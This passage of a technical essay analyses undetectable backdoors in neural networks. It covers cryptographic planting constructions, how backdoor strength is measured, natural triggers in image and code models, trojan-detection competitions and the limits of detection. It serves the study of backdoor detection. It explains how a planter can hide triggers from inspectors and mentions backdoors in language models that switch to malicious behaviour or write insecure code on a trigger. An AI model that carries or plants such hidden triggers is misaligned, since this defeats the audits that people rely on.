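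Here $s$ is a secret vector of length 1, $\gamma$ is a large number, $e$ is a small random error, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. Suppose we keep only the pairs with $z$ close to one half. In the null case, the remaining $y$'s are still ordinary normal lists. In the planted case, $\gamma\langle y,s\rangle$ is close to a half-integer for all of them, which is what the planter wants, with $k=\gamma s$.

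Points from this distribution lie in thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. With $\gamma=20$, the layers are one twentieth of a standard deviation apart, so close that the data's averages, variances and correlations differ from those of ordinary normal data by far too little to measure.

Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that a fast solver for this problem would yield a fast quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, cite a later, simpler proof that starts from ordinary learning with errors and does not need quantum computers. Lattice reduction can find a hidden direction when the data are almost perfectly precise, but the error $e$ here is too large for that. The quantum attack Anthropic released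 in November 2026 applies to certain structured lattices, so it does not undermine a proof based on arbitrary lattices.

To finish the proof, suppose a fast inspector could tell backdoored classifiers from honest ones. Someone with a batch of $y$'s of unknown origin could then use them as the $g_i$, train the $w_i$ honestly, and run the inspector on the resulting classifier to learn where the $y$'s came from. This would be a fast way to solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard.

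The guarantee is only computational. These networks have more features than input coordinates, so an inspector with unlimited time could try every direction and find the one with layers. Collins and colleagues compared the weights and outputs of clean and backdoored models with standard statistical tests and found no evidence of a difference, as the theorem predicts. This result adds little support for the hardness assumption, since simple tests would fail even if a clever, fast test existed.

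The key can be short. For an input with 10,000 coordinates, it might have 100 nonzero entries and a length of 20. The lattice problem behind the proof then has a dimension of about 100 instead of 10,000, so a key that changes fewer coordinates is less well protected.

#### The owner's key is worth nothing

This backdoor is replicable, since subtracting an original input from its triggered version gives the key. Its more serious weakness, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to Bogdanov and colleagues, is that an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Goldwasser and colleagues had earlier argued that the key changes an input far less than a naturally occurring adversarial example would.

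The likely reason is the scale of the features. Moving an input a distance of 1 in a random direction changes the angle inside each cosine by about a full turn. The new features then have a correlation of only about $3\times10^{-9}$ with the old ones, so unless the new input lands near other training data, it is about equally likely to get either class. The key moves an input by at least 2, so someone who doesn't know about the key should be able to reverse a decision with a smaller change after a few tries.

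The undetectability theorem still holds. Nobody can tell in a feasible time that the supplier tampered with the random numbers, but the tampering gave the supplier no advantage over other people.

### One layer of ReLUs

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a second white-box result, for a network whose features are $\max(0,\langle g_i,x\rangle)$, where the $g_i$ are again random and never trained. These features are ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The classifier averages the features and outputs "yes" if the average exceeds a threshold.

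The planter draws the $g_i$ from the planted distribution of sparse PCA, which has a variance of $1+\theta$ instead of 1 along a secret direction with few nonzero entries. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input raises the average feature and pushes the input over the threshold. The key can only turn a "no" into a "yes". Detecting the backdoor means solving sparse PCA, so in the range where sparse PCA is as hard as planted clique, the backdoor is white-box undetectable if the planted clique hypothesis holds.

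The stated range is too wide, however. Goldwasser and colleagues allow $\theta$ to be a constant and the key to have any number of nonzero entries up to about $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. Suppose there are 10,000 coordinates, 10,000 features, ten nonzero entries in the key, and $\theta=1$. The weights on those ten coordinates then have a variance of 1.1, which is seven standard errors above 1, so an inspector would find them by checking one coordinate at a time. To avoid this, a key with $s$ nonzero entries needs $\theta$ well below $s/\sqrt d$, which means that a key with few nonzero entries must also be weak.

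The owner's advantage is again doubtful. For an honest network, the average feature is about 0.40 times the length of the input, whatever the input's direction. With inputs of length 1 and $\theta=0.5$, a shift of length 4 along the secret direction raises the average from 0.40 to about 1.99. Multiplying the input by five, which anyone can do, also changes it by a length of 4 and raises the average just as much. Longer shifts favour the owner, but never by more than about 22%. The main benefit of the key is that its shift changes only a few coordinates.

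### Any network, if honest developers obfuscate

Kalavasis and colleagues wanted white-box undetectability for networks in general. They used obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but its code is very hard to understand. They needed a particular kind, indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two circuits of equal size give the same output on every input, no fast algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

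In this setting, an honest developer trains a network by any method, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. A dishonest developer does the same but adds a backdoor to the circuit before obfuscating it. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the backdoor is white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

The backdoored circuit stores a string of $2\lambda$ bits, and the backdoor activates when an input contains a $\lambda$-bit seed that a pseudorandom generator expands into that string. A pseudorandom generator stretches short random strings into longer ones that look random to any fast algorithm. Adding a signature check makes the backdoor non-replicable.

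To prove that nobody can detect the lock, suppose the developer had stored a truly random string instead of the generator's output. No fast algorithm could detect the change. The generator can produce at most $2^\lambda$ of the $2^{2\lambda}$ possible strings, so the chance that a random string has a seed is at most $2^{-\lambda}$, or $2^{-128}$ when $\lambda=128$. Without a seed, nothing can open the lock, so this circuit gives the same outputs as the honest one, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. The backdoored circuit is indistinguishable from the random-string circuit, so it is also indistinguishable from the honest one.

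This argument does not work for ordinary networks, because it needs the honest model to be an obfuscated circuit too. Kalavasis and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that developers have reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data, but this does not show that they currently do so. Bogdanov and colleagues call the honest models contrived, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) points out that indistinguishability obfuscation is still impractical. If a supplier delivered an obfuscated network today, the obfuscation itself would be a reason for suspicion.

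Kalavasis and colleagues also extend the construction to language models. A prompt has no low-order digits to hold a seed, so they assume that a secret message can be hidden in text without changing its apparent meaning. A prompt with the right hidden message switches the system from an honest model to a malicious one, which can behave in any way its maker wants. They do not show that this version is non-replicable, and they describe all their constructions as purely theoretical.

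### A backdoor that unlimited computing cannot detect

Bogdanov and colleagues need no obfuscation and no hardness assumption for undetectability, but they restrict the network in three ways:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix $A$ of independent standard normal numbers, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. Training never changes it. Since $m$ is much smaller than $n$, the layer compresses its input.
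- The later layers roughly preserve distances. They cannot move two nearby points far apart or bring two distant points close together, beyond fixed factors.
- Inputs are lists of whole numbers in a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels.

A random first layer that compresses data is a recognised technique in machine learning, because it roughly preserves the distances between typical inputs. The later layers are more unusual because they cannot compress at all. This rules out most classifiers, whose last layer typically reduces hundreds of numbers to a handful of classes.

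The key is a list $z$ of $n$ signs for which every entry of $Az$ is at most $\kappa\sqrt n$ in size, where $\kappa$ is tiny. For an input $x$,

$$A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax,$$

so the network gives almost the same output for both inputs, even though every coordinate differs. Cryptographers call such pairs collisions. Most adversarial examples are the opposite, small changes that have large effects.

#### Why the distance is so small

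The likelihood ratio is once again the number of solutions divided by its average, so undetectability depends on how much that number varies between random matrices. Take two random lists of signs and let $\rho$ be the number of places where they agree minus the number where they differ, divided by $n$. If the first list satisfies the condition on one row of $A$, the probability that the second does too rises by a factor of at most $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The $m$ rows are independent, so apart from a few extreme pairs,

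$$\frac{\mathbb E[N^2]}{\mathbb E[N]^2}\lesssim\mathbb E\left[(1-\rho^2)^{-m/2}\right]\approx1+\frac{m}{2n}.$$

The last step uses that $\rho^2$ averages $1/n$. Like the success probability in balanced 3-SAT, the factor is flat where two lists agree in exactly half their places, which keeps the number of solutions from varying much. The second-moment bound then gives a total variation distance of at most about $\tfrac12\sqrt{m/2n}$.

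Pairs of lists that are almost identical or almost opposite need separate treatment, because for them the factor is very large. Such pairs are so rare that they cost only a logarithm. The final bound is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac mn\log\frac nm},$$

plus a term that shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows. It applies to the complete network as well as to $A$, since the later layers come from the same training procedure in both cases and cannot add evidence.

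#### A fast test that comes close to the limit

Bogdanov and colleagues also found a simple test that nearly reaches this bound, which is to add up the squares of the entries of $A$. In an honest matrix, this sum averages $mn$. Planting makes each row almost perpendicular to $z$, which removes one of the $n$ directions in which the row could vary. This lowers the sum by about 1 per row.

With 10,000 columns and 100 rows, the total is about 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of 1,414. Planting lowers the total by 100. This gives the test an advantage of 0.028, and the bound above, without the logarithm, is 0.035. The test would give someone judging a single network almost no help, but 1,800 networks from the same planter would together show a shift of three standard deviations.

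This result is therefore stronger than the earlier white-box theorems in one way and weaker in another. No test, fast or slow, does well here, but a fast test does slightly better than chance. Its advantage, of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, is not negligible in the sense that Goldwasser and colleagues require. Their Fourier-feature backdoor gives fast tests only a negligible advantage, but slow tests can detect it.

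#### Backdoor strength

After the trouble with Fourier features, Bogdanov and colleagues wanted to measure what a key is worth. They define backdoor strength as

$$\frac{\text{smallest output difference that a fast outsider can reach}}{\text{largest output difference that the owner gets with the key}}.$$

The outsider may choose any two distinct inputs, while the owner must find a partner for whatever input is given. By this kind of comparison, the Fourier-feature backdoor has a strength below 1, and a strength of 1 or less means the key is useless.

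The strength of the paper's own backdoor grows like $2^{n/m}$ divided by roughly $\sqrt{nm}$ and by a factor that measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. With $n = 10{,}000$ columns and $m = 100$ rows, $\kappa$ can be as small as about $2^{-100}$, or $10^{-30}$. The best known fast algorithm for finding such a list of signs without the key only gets $\kappa$ down to about $\sqrt{m/n}$, which is 0.1 here.

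The theorem assumes that lattice problems are hard only to show that outsiders can't find good collisions without the key. If these problems turned out to be easy, outsiders could find such collisions too and the key would give no advantage, but the backdoor would be just as hard to detect.

The owner could also use the key honestly, by revealing $z$ to prove who trained the network, since nobody else could have found it in a feasible time.

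The guarantee is much weaker at practical sizes. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrate the backdoor on small pictures of clothing, with 784 pixels and a first layer of 256 rows. There $2^{n/m}$ is about 8 and $\sqrt{nm}$ is 448, so the formula guarantees a strength below 1, ignoring constants. Each later layer reduces the guaranteed strength further. With the common "leaky" version of the ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.01, every layer can reduce it by a factor of 100. A $\kappa$ as small as $2^{-100}$ requires weights with more than 100 binary digits. Many models store their weights in 16 bits, and rounding to that precision would add enough error to $Az$ to cap the strength at a few thousand.

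#### A numerical case

In another experiment, Bogdanov and colleagues planted keys in single layers with 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows, then ran three algorithms to look for equally good lists without the key. With 10 rows, the length of $Az$ was $1.6\times10^{-10}$ for the planted list and 0.03 for the best list any algorithm found. With 30 rows, the lengths were $3.3\times10^{-10}$ and 0.13. They estimated the strength at roughly $10^9$.

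This is far more than the theorem promises, because $\kappa$ is far smaller than the theorem allows. With $\kappa=10^{-9}$ and 10 rows, the expected number of natural solutions in an honest matrix is about $10^{-61}$, so a detector with unlimited time could detect the backdoor by checking whether any solution exists. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that statistical undetectability fails here and suggest that computational undetectability may survive. In one example with 30 rows, every row passed a standard test for normally distributed data.

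They also tried lattice reduction on matrices with up to 50 columns, and it found the planted list only if $\kappa$ was small enough. On larger matrices, they expect rounding errors to make it fail. But an inspector can calculate with more digits, so I put much less weight on this case than on the theorem.

### How far the theorems reach

| Theorem | Honest model | What secrecy assumes | What the key does |
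|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any model, seen only through its outputs | One-way functions | Sets the answer |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | One random cosine layer and a trained output | Hard lattice problems | Reverses the answer |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLUs | One random ReLU layer and a threshold | Hardness of planted clique | Turns "no" into "yes" |
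| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network after obfuscation | One-way functions and obfuscation | Sets the answer |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Random first layer, later layers that preserve distances | Nothing | Makes collisions |

Every white-box theorem here requires the honest model to contain something with a known distribution, either random numbers that training doesn't change or the output of an obfuscator. Choudhary and colleagues make this point about the 2022 results, which cover only single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution. That distribution serves as the null hypothesis. A language model has no such known distribution, because training adjusts nearly all its weights. The theorems therefore don't show whether a backdoor in such a model can be detected.

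Some recent work moves closer to practice. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, Choudhary and colleagues use sparse PCA to obtain computational undetectability for already trained image classifiers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier cryptographic backdoor in transformers, the standard architecture for language models. No fast algorithm can find an input that triggers this backdoor, even with access to the weights. But it falls short of full white-box undetectability, so an inspector might discover that it exists.

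The theorems also concern a different kind of trigger from the ones that worry most language-model auditors. Apart from the language-model construction of Kalavasis and colleagues, they give the owner altered inputs that a classifier gets wrong or a network confuses, not a model that writes insecure code whenever the prompt mentions a certain year. The definition of Goldwasser and colleagues excludes that backdoor, because it requires triggered inputs to be vanishingly rare and anyone might type a year. A planter who wants this kind of guarantee therefore needs a trigger that works like a password, rather than one that ordinary events can set off.

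Of these theorems, only the one by Bogdanov and colleagues relies on natural triggers to conceal the planted one. In their network, the planted solution is hidden among natural solutions, whose number grows exponentially with $m$. In the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Kalavasis and colleagues, the planted structure has no natural counterpart, and secrecy depends entirely on the detector's limited computing time.

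## How many natural triggers there are, and how many are needed to hide one more

Bogdanov and colleagues designed their network to have enough natural triggers to hide a planted one, and to have ones that resemble whatever an attacker might plant. Ordinary language models and image classifiers also have natural triggers, but nobody designed these models to have either property.

### A counting model

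The following toy model is an illustration and is not taken from the literature. Suppose an inspector can find every trigger in a model, and the number of natural triggers in an honest model follows a Poisson distribution with mean $L$. This is the usual distribution for counts of many independent and individually unlikely events, such as misprints in a book. Suppose also that planting adds one trigger and changes nothing else.

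If all triggers look alike, the inspector can use only their number, $k$. The likelihood ratio is then $k/L$, where $L$ is the average number of triggers in honest models, as it was for solutions of constraint problems. The best test outputs "planted" when $k$ is above $L$, and its advantage equals the largest single probability in the Poisson distribution. This advantage is 0.37 for $L=1$ and 0.04 for $L=100$, where the test flags 51% of planted models and 47% of honest ones.

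| Average number of natural triggers | Best possible advantage |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 16 | 0.10 |
| 64 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.04 |
| 1,600 | 0.01 |

For large $L$ the advantage is about $1/\sqrt{2\pi L}$, so halving it takes four times as many natural triggers. Planting several triggers is much riskier. With $L=100$, ten planted triggers shift the count by one standard deviation, which raises the advantage to 0.38.

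Variation in the number of natural triggers is what hides the extra one. If every honest model had exactly 100 triggers, a count of 101 would reveal the planted one. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so the count varies more when natural triggers are more numerous. Real counts could easily vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts, since some training runs go worse than others. If the count followed a geometric distribution with mean 100, its standard deviation would be about 100 instead of 10, and the best advantage would fall to 0.01.

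### Triggers that differ in kind

Triggers are not all alike, and an inspector can look at how long each one is, how reliably it works and what it makes the model do. Let $f$ be the probability density of these features among natural triggers and $g$ the density from which the planter draws. The likelihood ratio for a model with triggers $x_1,\dots,x_k$ becomes

$$\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{g(x_i)}{f(x_i)},$$

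so a trigger counts for more if planters favour its features and honest training rarely produces them. Over honest models this ratio averages 1, and its variance is

$$\frac1L\int\frac{g(x)^2}{f(x)}\,dx.$$

The integral is never less than 1, and it equals 1 only if the planter draws from exactly the natural distribution.

If $L=100$ and the planter always uses a kind of trigger that makes up 20% of the natural ones, the integral is $1/0.2=5$ and the variance is 0.05. An honest model has 20 triggers of this kind on average. The best possible advantage is 0.09, so the planted trigger is well hidden.

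If the planter's kind instead makes up only 0.1% of natural triggers, the integral is 1,000 and the variance is 10. An honest model has 0.1 such triggers on average, so an inspector who flags every model that contains one will flag all the planted models and only 9.5% of the honest ones, for an advantage of 0.90. The other 99.9 natural triggers do not help hide the planted one. The model would need 20,000 natural triggers to hide this trigger as well as the one in the first case.

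Differences in strength matter too. Suppose the strengths of natural triggers follow a bell curve, and those of planted triggers follow the same curve shifted up by $\mu$ standard deviations. The integral is then $e^{\mu^2}$. With a shift of one standard deviation, 100 natural triggers hide a planted one only as well as about 37 would with no shift, and with a shift of two, only as well as fewer than two would. Natural triggers therefore hide a planted one only when many of them share its kind and strength, so their total number can be very misleading.

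The toy model makes the inspector's job easier by assuming that the inspector can find every trigger and knows both $L$ and $f$. Rarity exposes a trigger only to someone who can find it. The keyed triggers of Goldwasser and colleagues have no natural counterparts, so they would be badly exposed in the toy model, but they stay hidden because no fast search can find them.

### Natural triggers in image classifiers

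The largest survey of natural triggers is still *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, from 2022. Tao and colleagues downloaded 56 normally trained models and searched them for natural counterparts of 20 published backdoor attacks. They found 315, with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the image made one classifier assign 94% of 50,000 test images to the same wrong class. The planted patch they compared it with covered 4.6% of the image.

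That is 5.6 natural triggers per model, but 5.6 is a poor estimate of $L$. The researchers looked for a trigger that worked well for each type of attack and a few target classes, so the total depends on how many searches they ran. A better method, borrowed from ecology, would be to count how often independent searches find the same trigger. A thousand searches from random starting points give 499,500 pairs of results. If five of those pairs match, there are around 100,000 triggers, or more if the search reaches some triggers more easily than others.

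The survey is more informative about which kinds of triggers occur naturally. On 20 classifiers of small images, natural patches succeeded 88% of the time on average. Unsurprisingly, pasting in half of an image from another class worked almost every time. But for WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image, the best natural counterparts succeeded only 32% of the time on average, and Tao and colleagues concluded that this type does not occur naturally. A model with no planted trigger might therefore have many natural triggers that resemble a planted patch, but it would have almost none that resemble a planted warp.

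Reese and colleagues approached the question through false alarms in the TrojAI programme. In most of the first twelve rounds, at least half of the competing teams misjudged between 4% and 14% of the clean models. The evaluators suspected natural triggers were responsible, so they searched the traffic-sign classifiers from round 11 for small patches like those used to plant triggers.

The search found working patches in both clean and tampered models. In some tampered models, it had rediscovered the planted trigger. Excluding those cases, success rates in clean and tampered models looked similar, which fits the toy model's assumption that planting adds a trigger without changing the others. However, none of the remaining patches of the planted type worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. The evaluators concluded that planted triggers are effectively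 a different class of attack.

Round 11 was an odd choice for this test, because natural triggers had caused little trouble there. Most teams had misjudged only one of its 108 clean models, compared with 36 of 252 in round 5. The experiment shows that planted patches stood out in a round where detectors already did well on clean models, but it doesn't explain why detectors misjudged clean models in the other rounds.

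### Natural triggers in language models

Researchers have known for years that short strings can badly disrupt a language model's output. One early method, universal adversarial triggers, starts with a meaningless sequence such as "the the the" and repeatedly swaps in the words that, on average over many inputs, push the model hardest towards a chosen output. The 2022 survey found triggers of at most ten words in all 14 language classifiers it examined, each with a success rate above 80%. For one film-review classifier, adding the single word "tomatoes" changed the label from positive to negative on 90% of the reviews tested.

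Glitch tokens, another kind of natural trigger, are vocabulary entries that rarely appeared in a model's training text, so the model never learned what to do with them. The best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described in 2023. Glitch tokens do little to hide a planted trigger, because an inspector can try every entry in the vocabulary and would not mistake a trigger made of ordinary words for a glitch token.

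The clearest sign that many strings can act as triggers comes from a 2023 competition analysed in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024). The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 target outputs. Contestants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. Finding strings that produced the right output was much easier than finding the planted ones. The best entries scored about 0.16 out of 1 for resemblance to the planted triggers, no better than sentences picked at random from text similar to the known triggers.

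This is informative about recovery but less so about detection, because everyone knew the model contained planted triggers. Some of the unintended triggers may also have been side effects of planting 1,000 others, in which case an honest model would not have them. The planted triggers may have been a recognisable kind after all. Maloyan and colleagues report that a search for one target's trigger went much faster when it started from a planted trigger for another target, which suggests the planted ones had something in common.

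The same doubt applies to other work on finding triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) observes that several earlier methods were never shown to recover the planted triggers. A method can score well by finding natural triggers in models that also contain planted ones.

#### A measurement from 2026

Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that very few studies had looked at natural triggers in large language models. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) have since searched for them in models that read and write code, covering 44 combinations of model, task and target. The triggers were new names for variables or functions, which don't change what the code does.

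The triggers' success rates varied widely. For UniXcoder, a small model trained to spot defects in code, the triggers changed 62% of its verdicts in one direction and 74% in the other. For writing summaries and repairing bugs, they succeeded about 1% to 22% of the time. Success rates averaged 5% for StarCoder and 7% for DeepSeek-Coder, the two larger models tested directly. In one example, renaming a variable from "id" to "jupyter_eid" made StarCoder describe a function that closes something as one that opens a project.

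For comparison, the researchers used two published attacks to plant triggers in the defect-spotting models, and the planted triggers worked nearly 100% of the time. Planted and natural triggers also had different effects inside the model. In the last of CodeBERT's twelve layers, a planted trigger moved the internal representation of a piece of code by 7.82 units on average, compared with 2.82 for a natural one. In the first layer, the natural trigger had the larger effect, at 0.97 units compared with 0.34. The planted triggers had little effect until layer 8, where their effect jumped.

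Chen and colleagues take this to mean that natural triggers are harder to detect, because code containing one stays mixed in with normal code. The same gap makes a planted trigger harder to hide, since few natural triggers resemble one that works every time and moves the last layer that far. But the gap partly reflects the researchers' choice of attacks, both of which were built to be reliable, and the measurements inside the model come from a single model and task.

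The models are also small by the standards of December 2026, or several years old. The newest evidence shows that natural triggers are common in language models and often weak, but it does not give a value of $L$ or $f$ for the models people use now.

#### Natural triggers that honest models share

Both surveys traced natural triggers mainly to the training data. Tao and colleagues built triggers that fooled three image classifiers and tried them on five others with different designs but the same training data. Most still worked more than 70% of the time. Triggers for code models also carried over best between models trained on the same data, and changing the training settings made little difference.

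Chen and colleagues identified some of the words responsible. One trigger for code search was "align_FN_loads_sam_filename", which made code rank higher in searches for "file". The word "filename" occurs unusually often in training examples that mention files. The full trigger moved a piece of code to 31% of the way down the list on average, but without "filename" it only reached 41%. The most biased words did little on their own, though, so listing suspicious words from the training data would not be enough to find the triggers.

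Natural triggers provide less cover when models share them. The toy model assumes that each honest model draws a new set of triggers. Suppose instead that, of 100 natural triggers, 90 appear in every model trained on the same data and only about ten vary. An inspector who knows the 90 can rule them out, which leaves only about ten to hide the planted trigger. The inspector's best advantage then rises from 0.04 to 0.13.

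### Is a backdoor just another feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data. They support this with two kinds of example from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

In the first example, they acted as the attacker and added hats to some of the cat pictures in the training set. The labels stayed correct and the pictures looked plausible, since cats sometimes wear hats. A model trained on them was then more likely to predict "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else. The second example needed no attacker, because adding a tennis ball to a photograph is enough to make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work which found that deer antlers have a similar effect in models trained on another image collection.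 It is hard to say why a detector should flag the hat but not the tennis ball.

If an honest photographer could have collected exactly the same pictures, nothing in the pictures can prove that an attacker made them. But an inspector can get around this problem with quite modest outside knowledge. Suppose the training set has 1,300 cat pictures, and other collections of cat photographs suggest that about one of them should include a hat. If 65 do, the inspector has very strong evidence that something unusual happened, even without a theory of how images are distributed, because hats don't naturally appear on 5% of cats. The argument therefore shows that some assumption is necessary, which is a much weaker claim than that planted triggers are indistinguishable from natural ones in practice.

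Khaddaj and colleagues make their own assumption, that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output changes when the training set gains one more example with the feature. For each of eight attacks, they estimated this by training 100,000 small models, each on a random part of the data. They then removed the training examples with the highest scores and trained again. The attacks had cut accuracy on triggered images to 11–76%, and retraining raised it to 83–85%.

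The assumption failed in one of the eight cases. In that case, the attacker had tampered with 5% of the training examples, so even a random half of the data contained far more tampered examples than the model needed to learn the trigger. Adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Scores based on the true strength ranked a tampered example above a clean one only 61% of the time. Training on random 30% subsets instead of random halves raised this to 99%.

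Khaddaj and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that a natural feature stronger than the planted one would make a better trigger anyway, so a defence has no reason to prefer the weaker one. That is sensible for someone who wants a safe model, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether sabotage took place, because every dataset has a strongest feature. The method removes a fixed share of the examples, usually 10%, even from a dataset that nobody has tampered with.

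### The limits of universal detection

Pichler and colleagues prove a related theorem about detectors that must work against every attack. The number of training examples such a detector needs grows with the square root of the number of possible examples. Among tables with a few columns, the bound is about ten examples for Iris, which records flower measurements, and $10^5$ for a table of heart patients. For small colour photographs, it is $10^{3697}$.

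A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean examples are equally likely to be any possible image, and tampered ones are equally likely to be any image from a secret, randomly chosen thousandth of them. The two distributions barely overlap, but an inspector who doesn't know the secret set sees random images either way and can't tell that they come from a smaller pool until some repeat. As in the birthday problem, repeats become likely once the number of examples reaches roughly the square root of the pool's size. The MNIST format for handwritten digits allows about $10^{1888}$ images, so the secret pool contains about $10^{1885}$. The square root of that is about $10^{942}$, which matches the published bound.

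This case also shows that the theorem has little bearing on real attacks. Images drawn this way are pure static, and a set chosen completely at random has no pattern for a model to learn. A real trigger has to follow some rule that a model can learn in training, and an inspector can look for that rule.

Pichler and colleagues also give a more realistic example, in which the attacker knows which test the detector will run. The data are points in a plane, and the detector checks whether their positions along one line have the expected distribution. The attacker moves half of 150 points and reverses their labels, while keeping the distribution along that line the same. The test finds nothing unusual, although the classifier trained on these points has changed. However, the attack hides the tampering only along that line. In the perpendicular direction, the example's formulas place the tampered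 points about seven standard deviations from the clean ones once labels are taken into account, so an inspector who also checked that direction would easily find them.

So the order of moves matters a great deal, because an attacker can design an attack around any fixed, published test but has a harder job when they must act before the inspector picks one. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific settings, and their theorem allows it whenever clean and tampered examples never overlap.

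They also complain that almost all published defences are tested only on tampered models, so nobody learns how often the defences raise false alarms. Because natural triggers are so common, these tests could miss most of a method's errors.

### Nobody knows the null distribution of trained weights

All of these calculations depend on the distribution of honest models. The theorems about random features could assume that distribution, but for a trained network, nobody can calculate the probability of a particular set of weights. Nobody can estimate it by counting either, because two training runs with different random seeds almost never end with the same weights.

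Two 2026 papers on trained image classifiers run into this problem. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* proves undetectability only against a reference model with random noise added to its weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* only conjectures undetectability.

An inspector can still estimate simpler things, such as how often clean models have a particular kind of trigger. If $n$ clean models have none, the average number per model is probably below $3/n$, since a higher average would produce at least one trigger 95% of the time. Thirty clean models without such a trigger therefore limit the false-alarm rate to about 10%, and limiting it to 1% takes 300. Even if all 24 language models in TrojAI's April 2024 round had been clean and free of the trigger, the inspector could only have concluded that clean models have, on average, fewer than 0.125 such triggers each.

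The clean models also have to be trained like the models being tested. In TrojAI's round 5, the models were trained on 11 datasets, but half of the clean models that most teams misjudged came from one of them, a set of Amazon grocery reviews. In rounds 4 and 5, the misjudged models also tended to have received stronger training against adversarial examples. Reese and colleagues could not say whether these conditions create natural triggers or merely confuse the detectors. Either way, a false-alarm rate measured on models with one training history may be badly wrong for models with another.

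## Why planting by gradient descent differs from planting by sampling

Planting a solution in a random constraint problem leaves everything else about the problem as random as before. Likewise, the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Bogdanov and colleagues change only how the planter draws some of the network's random numbers. The honest training algorithm then runs on unchanged data.

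Poisoning plants a trigger by slipping bad examples into the training data. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a model's weights in whatever direction reduces its error on a batch of examples. If some of those examples pair a trigger with bad behaviour, part of the adjustment teaches the model that pairing. Unlike sampling, this procedure has no step that keeps the weights typical of clean training. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoning would probably fail their definition of undetectability, because spectral methods look for training examples that a model represents in an unusual way.

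### A regression with a hidden shift

A small made-up regression problem illustrates the difference. A model predicts a number from 100 inputs by multiplying each input by its own weight and adding the results. Honest training fits the weights to 10,000 samples by least squares. The inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and the noise in the outputs has a standard deviation of 1. Each fitted weight then differs from its true value by a random error with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$.

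Suppose that the inspector knows the true weights and that poisoning shifts the fitted weights by 0.1 along some direction $u$, a unit vector with 100 entries. If the inspector also knows $u$, measuring the error along it is enough to detect the poisoning, because the shift is 0.1/0.01, or 10 standard deviations.

If the inspector doesn't know $u$, the best test is to add up the squared errors of all the weights. Measured in units of $0.01^2$, this total averages 100 in a clean model, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200}$, or 14.1. The shift adds $10^2=100$, so it still stands out by about 7 standard deviations.

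| Shift | Direction known | Direction unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 standard deviations | 7.1 standard deviations |
| 0.03 | 3 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.07 |

A shift of 0.01 is therefore well hidden from anyone who doesn't know the direction, since even the best test has an advantage of only about 0.03. But such a shift is also nearly useless, because the planter has to add $100u$ to the input, ten times the length of a typical input, to raise the output by 1 beyond what the true weights would give. With a shift of 0.1, adding $10u$ is enough.

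A planter can hide a larger shift in a model with more weights, but the size of that shift grows slowly. If the error in each weight stays at 0.01, hiding a shift ten times as large takes 10,000 times as many weights.

A planter who samples can hide a trigger much better than one who poisons. The errors in a clean model already have a combined length of about 0.1 and point in a random direction. The planter can therefore pick $u$ at random, draw a length from the distribution of clean error lengths, and add an error of that length along $u$ to the true weights. The resulting weights have exactly the same distribution as clean ones, so no test of the weights can detect the planting unless the inspector knows something about $u$. The shift along $u$ is about 0.1, the same size as the one that stood out by 7 standard deviations under poisoning, but here it replaces the natural errors instead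 of adding to them.

The inspector can still find $u$ by subtracting the true weights from the fitted ones, but this doesn't prove that anyone planted it, because every honestly trained model has a similar shift in some direction. To do the same in a neural network, the planter would have to know the distribution of clean weights, which nobody knows.

#### Triggers that clean data never contain

Poisoning takes the fewest poisoned samples when the trigger never occurs in the clean data, but it can then be easy to detect. Suppose one of the 100 inputs is zero in every clean sample. A few poisoned samples can set its weight to almost anything, because the clean samples have no effect on it. But gradient descent on clean data alone would never have moved that weight, so an inspector who knows its starting value will notice any change. In a neural network, each weight affects the response to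 many inputs, so the trade-off between using few samples and avoiding detection is less severe.

#### Making room with noise

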